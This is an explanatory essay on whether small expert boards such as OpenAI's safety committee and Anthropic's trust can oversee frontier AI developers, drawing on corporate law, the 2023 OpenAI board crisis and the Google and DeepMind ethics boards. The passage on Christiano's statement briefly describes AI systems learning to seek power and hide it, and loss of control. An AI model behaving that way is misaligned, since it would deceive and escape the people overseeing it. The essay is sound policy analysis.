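# Can Small Expert Boards Oversee Frontier AI Developers?

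## What safety-focused governance bodies are and what they need to work

A safety-focused governance body is a board, committee, trust or council whose stated duties include keeping a company's work safe for the public. Several frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can halt a release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) that elects part of its board of directors. Each body has only a few members, chosen for their expertise or their independence from the business.

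Whether a small board can restrain a company that is racing its rivals depends largely on who has the legal power to order the company's management to stop. That also affects whether the public should rely on such boards or on formal regulation, meaning binding public rules enforced by an authority independent of the developers.

### How a company is governed

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Delaware's rules matter most for AI, since Anthropic is a Delaware company and Delaware's attorney general was one of two who set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director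 with or without cause. The board also hires and fires executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide.

Directors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty to the organisation and its purpose. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company, never for private gain. They may not break the law for profit, and they must try in good faith to ensure that the company has compliance policies and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires them to read the important information critically before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that disinterested directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Directors generally breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent.

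Whose interests directors' loyalty serves matters for safety. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware company may weigh other people's interests only so far as this benefits the shareholders financially. A director can still argue for holding back a dangerous model, because lawsuits and scandals cost shareholders money. That argument gets weaker when the danger falls on people other than the shareholders who profit.

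### Changing whom directors answer to

Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

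Almost nobody can enforce this balancing requirement. Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Shareholders can sue over the balancing only if they together own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on an exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. In a private company worth $100 billion, a 2% stake is worth $2 billion. Directors who make an informed and disinterested decision are also protected unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

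Delaware's courts first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026, in a case described in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). A private PBC raised money from two existing investors on terms that would lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. Directors who sell control of a conventional company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance competing interests. It dismissed the claims, largely because the plaintiffs had complained about the financial side of the deal and had not challenged the balancing as a whole.

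Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust, so she is not a neutral commentator, but her reading fits the statute. Under that reading, a board has equally strong protection against angry investors whether it shelves a profitable model on safety grounds or releases it. The case was about a financing, so a PBC board that gave up revenue for safety would still have no ruling directly on point.

The PBC form leaves shareholders' voting power unchanged, but a nonprofit parent takes over the power to choose directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company. The foundation has its own board and no shareholders. In nonprofits such as hospitals, sitting directors choose their successors, a practice that Morley and colleagues compare to the way Anthropic's trustees pick theirs. Investors therefore cannot vote out people chosen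 this way, and hardly anyone else can.

A purpose trust can also take over votes from investors. It holds property for a purpose, not for named beneficiaries who could take the trustees to court, so someone else has to police it. Under the Delaware statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, this is an "enforcer" appointed under the trust's terms or by the state's Court of Chancery. Someone with only a general public interest in the purpose ordinarily has no right to ask the court to appoint one. If the trust holds shares that carry the right to elect directors, its trustees choose some of the directors whom investors would otherwise choose. Anthropic combined a purpose trust with the PBC form.

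### Four kinds of body

Safety-focused governance bodies differ most in what they can make a company do.

An advisory board gives opinions that the company may ignore. Its members can publish their objections or resign, and hope that employees, customers or the press take notice. A company can instead sign a contract that makes an outside board's decisions binding. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that even then nobody can force the company to comply. The worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract.

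A board committee is a group of directors who exercise powers delegated by the full board. Delaware law allows a committee nearly all of the board's authority, though it cannot change the bylaws or approve most matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. OpenAI's SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The weakness of a committee is that the full board decides who sits on it and what powers it has.

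A controlling board can dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder has the authority to reverse the decision. OpenAI's nonprofit board was in that position in 2023.

An outside body that elects directors, such as the LTBT, influences decisions through the people it puts on the board but does not run the company. Under Delaware law, when a special class of shares elects a director, only the holders of that class can remove that director without cause. Once seated, though, the director owes fiduciary duties to the company, like every other director. This kind of power works slowly, so it may shape a company over years but be little use against a launch planned for next week.

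In 2023, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier listed the main choices in designing an ethics board. Most of the boards they wrote about were advisory, but the list is still a good guide to how much depends on the details. The board's purpose could be advising directors, overseeing releases, supporting risk assessments, reviewing risk management, interpreting the company's principles or hearing from whistleblowers. It can belong to the company or be a separate legal entity. Its designers must also decide how members are appointed and removed, how many there are, and what expertise, hours and pay they have. The remaining choices are how the board votes, whether its decisions are binding, and what money, information and access to outside experts it gets. Procedural rules matter because a board that needs too large a majority will tend not to act, and one that can meet only when the company asks is no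 use in an emergency.

### Five conditions for stopping something dangerous

To stop a developer from releasing a model that it should not release, an overseer must be informed in time, understand the information, have the authority to act, and choose to act. Its decision must also hold.

A governance body needs to receive information in time to act on it. Directors get most of their information from the managers they supervise, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. Schuett and colleagues describe how a company may, even unintentionally, withhold facts, overemphasize flattering ones, send material late or bury the important part in a long document. Members who work inside the company have better networks for gathering information, while outsiders depend on public information and whatever the company shares. Whistleblowers can fill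 gaps, although their reports may be too negative, whereas managers' reports tend to be too positive. Schuett and colleagues expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assurance providers.

A board needs to understand the information it receives. Judging whether a test result means that a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialised knowledge. Schuett and colleagues doubt that most members of an ethics board would have the expertise even to review a company's risk management, and part-time members may lack the time. A board can hire its own experts if the company hasn't already hired them.

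*It has the authority to act.* Charters and bylaws address this condition, so it is the easiest to check from outside. The authority must also suit the danger. A right to be consulted does not let the body stop a release. The power to dismiss the chief executive might, but dismissal is such a drastic response to a disagreement over one model that directors may hesitate to use it.

*The board must choose to act.* The law allows directors to be cautious but seldom requires it. Members may also have personal reasons to go along with the company, such as owning its shares. Under Delaware's public benefit corporation statute, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest when a director balances profit against public benefit, unless it would in an ordinary company. Schuett and colleagues conclude that most of a board's value depends on its members and their willingness and ability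 to pursue its mission. These qualities are hard to observe, because a board that has never refused anything may be timid or may have had no reason to refuse.

A board's decisions need to hold, but even lawful ones can be undone. Senior management can disband an internal board, and shareholders can replace directors who displease them. Schuett and colleagues mention employees' threats to leave as one way to make a company heed its ethics board. Such threats are serious because talent is so scarce in the industry, but they work equally well against a board that blocks something employees want.

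Overseers with enough power to stop a company can also use it badly, which raises the question of who checks them. Schuett and colleagues raised this question but left it open, beyond floating a central "meta oversight board" to watch over the others. Delaware law gives the job to large shareholders in a PBC and to an enforcer in a purpose trust. State attorneys general can step in where a nonprofit is in charge, as California's and Delaware's did over OpenAI's restructuring. But anyone who can overrule a mistaken overseer can probably also overrule one that is right, so a stronger check makes a decision to stop less certain to hold.

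### How common board oversight is

The best count comes from safety frameworks, the rules that developers publish for testing their models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers, from SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0%, where the company never mentions the matter, to 100%, with 25% for a partial treatment and 90% for an excellent one. One researcher did the initial scoring on governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

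Standards taken from nuclear power are severe for such a young industry, and overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. The researchers found board-level risk committees at three of the twelve companies: OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Anthropic. That count is generous, because they also noted that Anthropic had no designated risk committee. Anthropic earned its 25% on this criterion because its full board approves the policy and receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. It scored far better on a related criterion, oversight by a body outside the board, because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

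| Developer | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 33% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 20% |

A high score on one measure does not make a framework strong overall. Naver's framework scored 90% for giving the board or a risk management committee the final decision, but it was the second weakest of the twelve overall. Formal authority is also of little use to a board that receives no information. Seven of the companies, including OpenAI, scored 0% on internal audit, and none of the twelve promised to let third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test developers' models, report their findings without interference.

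These grades all assess documents, and Stelling and colleagues say that companies' conduct may be better or worse. Google DeepMind received a zero because its framework describes no board committee. An earlier version named three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions, but the later version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". This change lowered its score on a related criterion, though the councils may still meet. Anthropic's scores are for a policy from May 2025 that it replaced in February 2026. Companies can also fail to keep written promises. Elon Musk's company xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the customary report on its testing.

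## The case for and against relying on a few experts

At most frontier AI developers, the chief executive has wide discretion over whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues found that boards seldom had enough oversight to challenge that decision. Defenders of expert boards therefore compare a few specialists who can object to a release with one executive who has strong commercial reasons to go ahead, while critics compare the same specialists with a public authority. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference in comparison.

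### The argument for expert boards

The argument for a small expert board has five premises: its members see confidential evidence early, know enough to judge it, can act in days while a new law takes years, can stop a step that is lawful but dangerous, and are not bound by rules written for last year's models. If all five are true, the board can prevent a release that outsiders would not have known to worry about.

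Early access is the advantage outsiders find hardest to match. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, the LTBT received the company's decision to deploy a model before deployment, together with a report on safeguards and any internal or outside feedback. Lawmakers get much less information. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), prepared for a Senate hearing, she wrote that without independent audits, lawmakers have to rely on the companies' own account of what they are doing and why it is safe.

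The premise about expertise rests on how immature the science is. Toner told the senators that researchers have no agreed method for measuring how dangerous a model is, and that experts disagree wildly. Without a standard test, someone has to judge from partial evidence, and a person who has spent years on the problem will probably judge better than a generalist. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most of those people work for the developers, but several outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, already have much of the relevant skill. So the premise is a good reason to involve experts, but a weaker reason to seat them on a company's board.

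Advocates most often argue that expert boards can act faster than governments. *The AI power paradox*, an essay on the website of DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, makes a typical version of the argument, claiming that AI is so complex and moves so fast that governments will find it "almost impossible" to make relevant rules at a reasonable pace. A board can meet the same day, but its members may not be able to do anything sensible at that meeting. In *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, David Shrier of Imperial College London said that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in six weeks, "barely enough time to schedule a board meeting". He thought OpenAI's operations had clearly outgrown its directors' ability to oversee them. Speed is also less of an advantage over an existing regulator that can issue orders than over a legislature that has yet to pass a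 bill.

When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it relied on the premise that lawful steps can be dangerous. The general public has no contract with a company, so it can't bargain over harm from the company's conduct the way customers and suppliers can. Economists call such harms externalities. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unprecedentedly large, and the kinds of laws that restrain other hazardous industries had not yet caught up with AI. It therefore wanted trustees to stay out of everyday business and focus on extreme events, for instance by ensuring that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks even if a rival got to market first. California and the European Union have since adopted rules for frontier developers, so the legal gap has narrowed.

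Some economic theory supports the last premise, flexibility. Nobody can write a contract that covers every future event, so the parties give one of them the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which economists call a residual right of control. A board's power to halt a release is similar because it covers dangers that nobody foresaw when the rules were drafted. This discretion lets directors be stricter than an outdated rule, but it also lets them approve a release that a good rule would have blocked.

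### Two attempts to use a board seat

Open Philanthropy, a foundation, acted on reasoning like this in March 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit research group. It recommended a grant of $30 million over three years (*OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. The foundation took no equity and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

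Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence events far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend heavily on a small chance of a very large effect. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a 2017 post on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's blog, suggests a less flattering interpretation, in which OpenAI's real gain was a respected funder's endorsement of it as a safety project, and that endorsement was the main thing Open Philanthropy gave in exchange for the seat. If so, an expert who joins a board gives the company credibility whether or not he changes anything it does.

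Open Philanthropy did plan to ask, in its reviews, whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities, which is the right test. But the grant page dates from the start of the partnership, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication, so it is evidence only of what the foundation hoped to get from the partnership.

Nine years later, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the case with much more alarm. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them. His main worry is that AI systems will soon do AI research unaided. They could then produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade,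 while developers still train them in ways that may teach them to seek power and hide it. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano joined anyway because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it responded well. A developer can strengthen its safeguards, slow down or publish evidence about its risks without anyone's permission. If he is right about the timing, a statute that takes three years to pass might come too late, and a seat on the board may be more useful than one on a legislative commission. But he also wrote that reaching an acceptable level of risk would require domestic and international coordination, which one company's directors cannot provide. He also asked outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which suggests he doesn't think having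 good people on the board is enough.

### Whether a board can trust what it hears

Toner's own board, at OpenAI, is the usual example of one that depended on management for information. Fortune (2024) reported her allegation that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, always had an innocent-sounding explanation for whatever worried the directors. After years of this, she said, the four who dismissed him in November 2023 "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, but its new directors published a defence of him within days.

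Bret Taylor and Larry Summers were answering an essay in The Economist by Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had left. According to Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, Toner and McCauley still supported dismissing Altman because the board had a duty to provide independent oversight. Altman had since returned to the board and senior safety staff had left, which they thought was a bad sign for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance. The reply, also covered in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024), cited a review that found the old board had not acted out of concern about the pace of development or about statements to investors, customers or business partners. Taylor and Summers also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly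 daily contact.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The finding that Taylor and Summers cited is about the old board's motives. Neither that finding nor Altman's openness with new directors establishes whether he was candid with the old board. Personal impressions of a chief executive, good or bad, are a poor way to find out what he has left out.

Suppose that five board members vote on whether a model is safe to release, and that each is right 70% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three members are right (about 31%), that four are (36%), and that all five are (17%). Under the same assumptions, a larger board would do better still, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

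All of the improvement comes from members outvoting one another's mistakes. If the five know only what they read in one briefing from management, and each is right exactly when the briefing is sound, then every vote is unanimous and the board is right 70% of the time, the same as any one member. Adding more experts who rely on the same briefing would not help. Real boards fall somewhere between these extremes, because a sharp reader can catch a weak argument that everyone else has accepted, but not a failed test that the briefing omits.

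The natural remedy is to give directors more than one source of information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for internal auditors, employees who check the company's own controls. They can examine individual models, the systems built around them and the company's governance, and continue to do so as the technology changes. Toner recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and the use of outside auditors, who might need a federal licence. She called such auditors a middle ground between secrecy and full disclosure, because a company can show confidential material to a vetted partner without publishing it.

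These are good answers, but managers could deny an internal audit team staff or access, and Toner's remedies need legislation. The best remedy for a board's ignorance therefore depends partly on regulation.

### Money, staff and suppliers

Even a well-informed board has to be able to enforce its decisions. Toner wrote that her time at OpenAI had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Developers need billions of dollars for chips and data centres, and they compete for researchers who want to work where the most advanced work is being done. Toner said that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done, when the safety work should determine the launch date.

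*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, explains the problem by extending an older theory. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by adopting a dirtier policy. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, feels little responsibility for the damage and sells. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and adopt the dirty policy themselves. Hart and Zingales's remedies all take power from ordinary shareholders, and so do OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trust.

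According to the chapter, though, ordinary shareholders were the wrong people to guard against. AI developers pay scarce researchers partly in shares, and large technology companies both invest in the developers and supply their computing power. These groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", want profit as much as any investor does, and they can cripple the company by leaving. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so employees stood to lose a lot if the board put the business at risk. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

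The chapter explains the reversal of Altman's dismissal in these terms, though it presents the explanation only as speculation. Employees who threatened to leave may have been protecting their shares, but they may also have thought that the directors had behaved badly, and outsiders could not distinguish these motives from the threat alone.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, reached a similar conclusion in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, a December 2023 article in the Harvard Business Review. He argued that investors with no vote at OpenAI could still get what they wanted by hiring Altman and his colleagues, which he likened to buying the company without paying its shareholders. He thought even a watertight ban on chasing profit wouldn't have helped much, because investors would have put their money into a company with a vaguer charter. This last point troubles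 defenders of boards more than anything about OpenAI's particular directors, since it applies to any developer that restrains itself while its rivals do not.

The Harvard chapter considers some ways to change these incentives. A company could grant employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Whoever measured safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay, and because the awards usually run for three years, they would do little to address a danger that may surface in twenty. A company could also pay people in cash instead of equity. It could raise the cash through bonds that it repays only if it misses its social goals, or through cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, but few investors want to buy either.

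The law can also change what directors may consider. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, puts most weight on one term of OpenAI's restructuring agreements with the two attorneys general, which requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions. This removes a legal excuse for giving in to investors, though it does not keep engineers from resigning.

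An article in Lawfare draws a different lesson from OpenAI's troubles, which is that companies should keep their internal overseers but insulate them better from the profit motive and the ordinary chain of command. That seems right but incomplete, because a company with well-insulated directors still needs its staff and servers after a difficult vote.

### Who chooses the experts, and whom they answer to

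The people being supervised generally help choose their supervisors. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees of the LTBT after a year-long search. Morley and colleagues note that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before choosing their successors. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Taylor chairs both the nonprofit's board and the board of the company it controls.

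Someone has to make the first appointments, and founders who sincerely want restraint may choose people capable of imposing it. But this can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. A company looking for thoughtful people who understand the technology will tend to find people who share its outlook, and may never notice whom it passed over. Tallarita recommends appointing directors with different viewpoints and more "cognitive distance" than usual, and rewarding them for putting in time and arguing.

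Such people are hard to find, because the field is small. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its 2017 grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became one of Anthropic's first trustees. He now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

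None of this is improper, and Open Philanthropy published the relationships itself. Its staff thought that shared values combined with different starting assumptions would make discussion productive, and people who know one another well may pass on bad news sooner. But former colleagues have often read the same papers and made the same assumptions, so they will often make the same mistakes.

Using the same few people also has a more obvious drawback. In his government post, Christiano will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. Evaluating frontier models was a large part of his work there, so the public lost much of his expertise when the OpenAI Foundation gained it. Developers could ease the shortage of experts by recruiting people from biosecurity, cybersecurity or auditing who understand hazards and have no obligations to the AI companies.

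The public has no say in these appointments. A director who puts the risk of catastrophe at 4% in the coming year has to decide for billions of people how much of that risk to tolerate. Another article in Lawfare describes a possible "severe accountability problem" at nonprofits, whose boards don't face votes or lawsuits from shareholders. It also warns that such boards may be too cautious and delay large benefits.

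A purpose trust has enforcers, but their incentives may not match its purpose. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and its larger long-standing shareholders can sue the LTBT's trustees. According to the Harvard chapter, shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but they would presumably not sue trustees who allowed something unsafe and profitable.

Defenders can reply that the chief executive has no public mandate either, and that a second opinion from somebody with no shares in the company is better than none. That's true, and it is a reason to have a board, but it doesn't mean everyone else should accept the board's answer as final.

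### One overseer, or several

A board that is fairly good at everything may still fail at the critical moment. Stopping a dangerous release requires five conditions: timely information, understanding, authority, willingness to act and a decision that holds. To use invented numbers, suppose each condition is met with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. The board then succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and fails about two times out of three.

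A second overseer helps if it has its own information and its own power to halt the release. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is then 1 − (1 − 0.33)², or 0.55. If both depend on the same company report, neither can act until it arrives, and the chance falls to 0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)²), or 0.52. The drop is small because the report usually arrives. If it arrived only 40% of the time, the chance of success could not exceed 0.4, no matter how many overseers were added.

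| Illustration: chance that at least one overseer stops the release | 1 overseer | 2 overseers | 3 overseers | 10 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own information, which arrives 80% of the time | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| All depend on one report, which arrives 80% of the time | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| All depend on one report, which arrives 40% of the time | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

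One overseer with the more reliable report does slightly better than three overseers with the less reliable report. A company that wants better oversight should probably make its reports more reliable before adding another committee.

The model is crude. Its conditions are probably not independent, because directors who understand a danger are more likely to act on it, which would make 0.33 too pessimistic. But a staff revolt could defeat two overseers at once, so the second may add less than the table implies. The calculation also leaves out mistaken halts, which become more common as more bodies gain the power to stop a release.

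Tallarita raises a problem that extra boards would not fix. A residual right of control is useful only while the AI can be controlled, and he asks what happens if it no longer can be. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'*, reports him arguing that it would then be too late for a board to act. It would also be too late for a regulator, so the objection applies to late intervention by anyone. A board that can stop a model's training or refuse to release it has at least some chance of acting early.

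### Whether useful boards can replace regulation

Cases where a board led a company to a safer decision than its chief executive would have made alone are enough to show that boards are useful, but not that they can replace regulation. Replacing regulation would require a working board at every developer able to build a dangerous model, including those whose founders don't want one. Each board would have to resist investors, staff and suppliers when the most money was at stake, and the public would need some recourse if it gave way. Yet few developers have even a risk committee on the board, and a careful board can halt only its own company, while a rival may release a similar model a few months later.

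Few of the people quoted on either side argue that expert boards should replace government regulation. Taylor and Summers rejected what Toner and McCauley wrote about OpenAI but agreed with them that AI needs effective regulation. Anthropic called its trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to hold it out as an example for others. Tallarita wants companies to keep trying to combine profit with safety and thinks good governance can help during a transitional phase, but he also wants governments to prepare legal controls like those used against nuclear proliferation. The Harvard chapter casts doubt on every corporate remedy it examines, and it ends with advice to citizens who take the threat seriously not to leave the problem to "private ordering", meaning arrangements companies make for themselves.

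The replacement claim is most nearly explicit in lobbying. According to the Lawfare article on insulating overseers, OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley argued that self-regulation, or waiting for Congress to regulate, was the best way forward, most prominently when they opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The article treats waiting for Congress as probably the same as self-regulation. That is a little unfair to anyone who sincerely prefers one federal law to fifty state laws, though the practical result is the same until Congress passes one.

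Hoffman's complaint about the 2017 grant is also relevant here. A respected researcher on a company's board may reassure lawmakers that somebody competent is in charge, and so weaken the case for rules the researcher wants. Christiano seems to have anticipated this, since he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board-level AI safety committee. This would extend the practice to companies that would not adopt it voluntarily, and it would give committee members a legal mandate that their colleagues could not withdraw. It would do less to address the other objections. A founder could still fill the committee with friends, and managers could still write its briefings, unless the statute also specified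 who may serve and what the company must show them.

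## Advisory and external boards at Google, Axon and Meta

Google, Meta and Axon (which makes Tasers and police body cameras) each set up an outside board voluntarily and wrote the board's rules itself. The boards' histories are therefore good evidence of how much experts can do with the powers a company is willing to give them, although most of these experts dealt with products much simpler than a frontier model.

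### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its members included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2019), wrote that the council would meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. It did not pay the members, according to Futurism.

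One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April a group of employees published a letter demanding her removal over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views (Fortune, 2019). Business Insider counted more than 500 signatures and reported that Acquisti had already stepped down, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates had soon signed, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019). On 4 April Google abolished the council. In a note added to Walker's announcement, it said only that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

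The council had never met. One of its members, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that they would have spent a full day at their first meeting looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition. That was at least a quarter of all the time Google expected from the members. Google told her it wanted forceful critics who knew things its own staff did not, and she thought it had found them. She expected everyone to be less safe without the council, including the minorities in whose name people had attacked it.

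Bryson had agreed to join the council and was defending it, but she wrote that Google never meant it to have executive control. In her account, even if everything had gone well, Google would have had a better-tested policy that it could adopt, change or drop.

MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked a dozen outside experts what had gone wrong. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, wanted a council with authority to reject projects. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or products. She also pointed out that Google had never explained how it chose the members. Vox made a more modest proposal, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), that the council should publish specific recommendations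 and Google should say whether it had followed them and why. Google would still have made every decision, but ignoring advice would have been more awkward.

The employees had no formal role in Google's governance, but they influenced the council more than its members influenced the company. Google had also dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. Because the council had not yet advised on anything, few people outside it had a reason to defend it.

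### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in January 2014, sought a board with much more than advisory power. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine 1843, that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement would give an ethics board control of the core technology if DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. This came from one anonymous source. Another said that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

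If the report is right, Google gave up a great deal on paper. But the board's main power would begin only when somebody decided that the technology had arrived, and Google and DeepMind could dispute when that was. Because the founders were members, the board was also better placed to protect DeepMind from Google than to oversee DeepMind on the public's behalf. The board worked in secret, and the public learned of it through a leak, according to a Guardian report that the Oxford Martin School reproduced. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to name the members or confirm that they had ever met.

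DeepMind was more open about an independent panel it set up to review its health business, which handled British hospital patients' data. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. They said Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder in charge, had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its governance was more radical than Bracken had expected, because members owed no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health business, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice.

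DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. In spring 2021 they told staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Google was DeepMind's only shareholder and covered its losses, which came to £282 million in 2017. DeepMind's strongest leverage was that its researchers might leave, but this evidently wasn't enough to secure the structure its managers wanted.

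A later dispute concerned military work. Turner (2026), a former DeepMind researcher, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google bought the laboratory on an explicit promise never to use its AI for military purposes. Google's 2018 principles also ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people. Google removed that prohibition in February 2025, in a post that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote. In April 2026 Google signed a deal letting the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations.

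Turner campaigned against the deal and resigned over it, so his account gives only one side. Hassabis told an interviewer that he had not compromised on the 2014 terms. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that companies needed to work with governments, and that the principles had always been about whether benefits substantially outweighed harms. That may be a defensible policy, but it is different from a promise to stay out of a whole field, and the ethics board did not preserve that promise, whatever its powers were.

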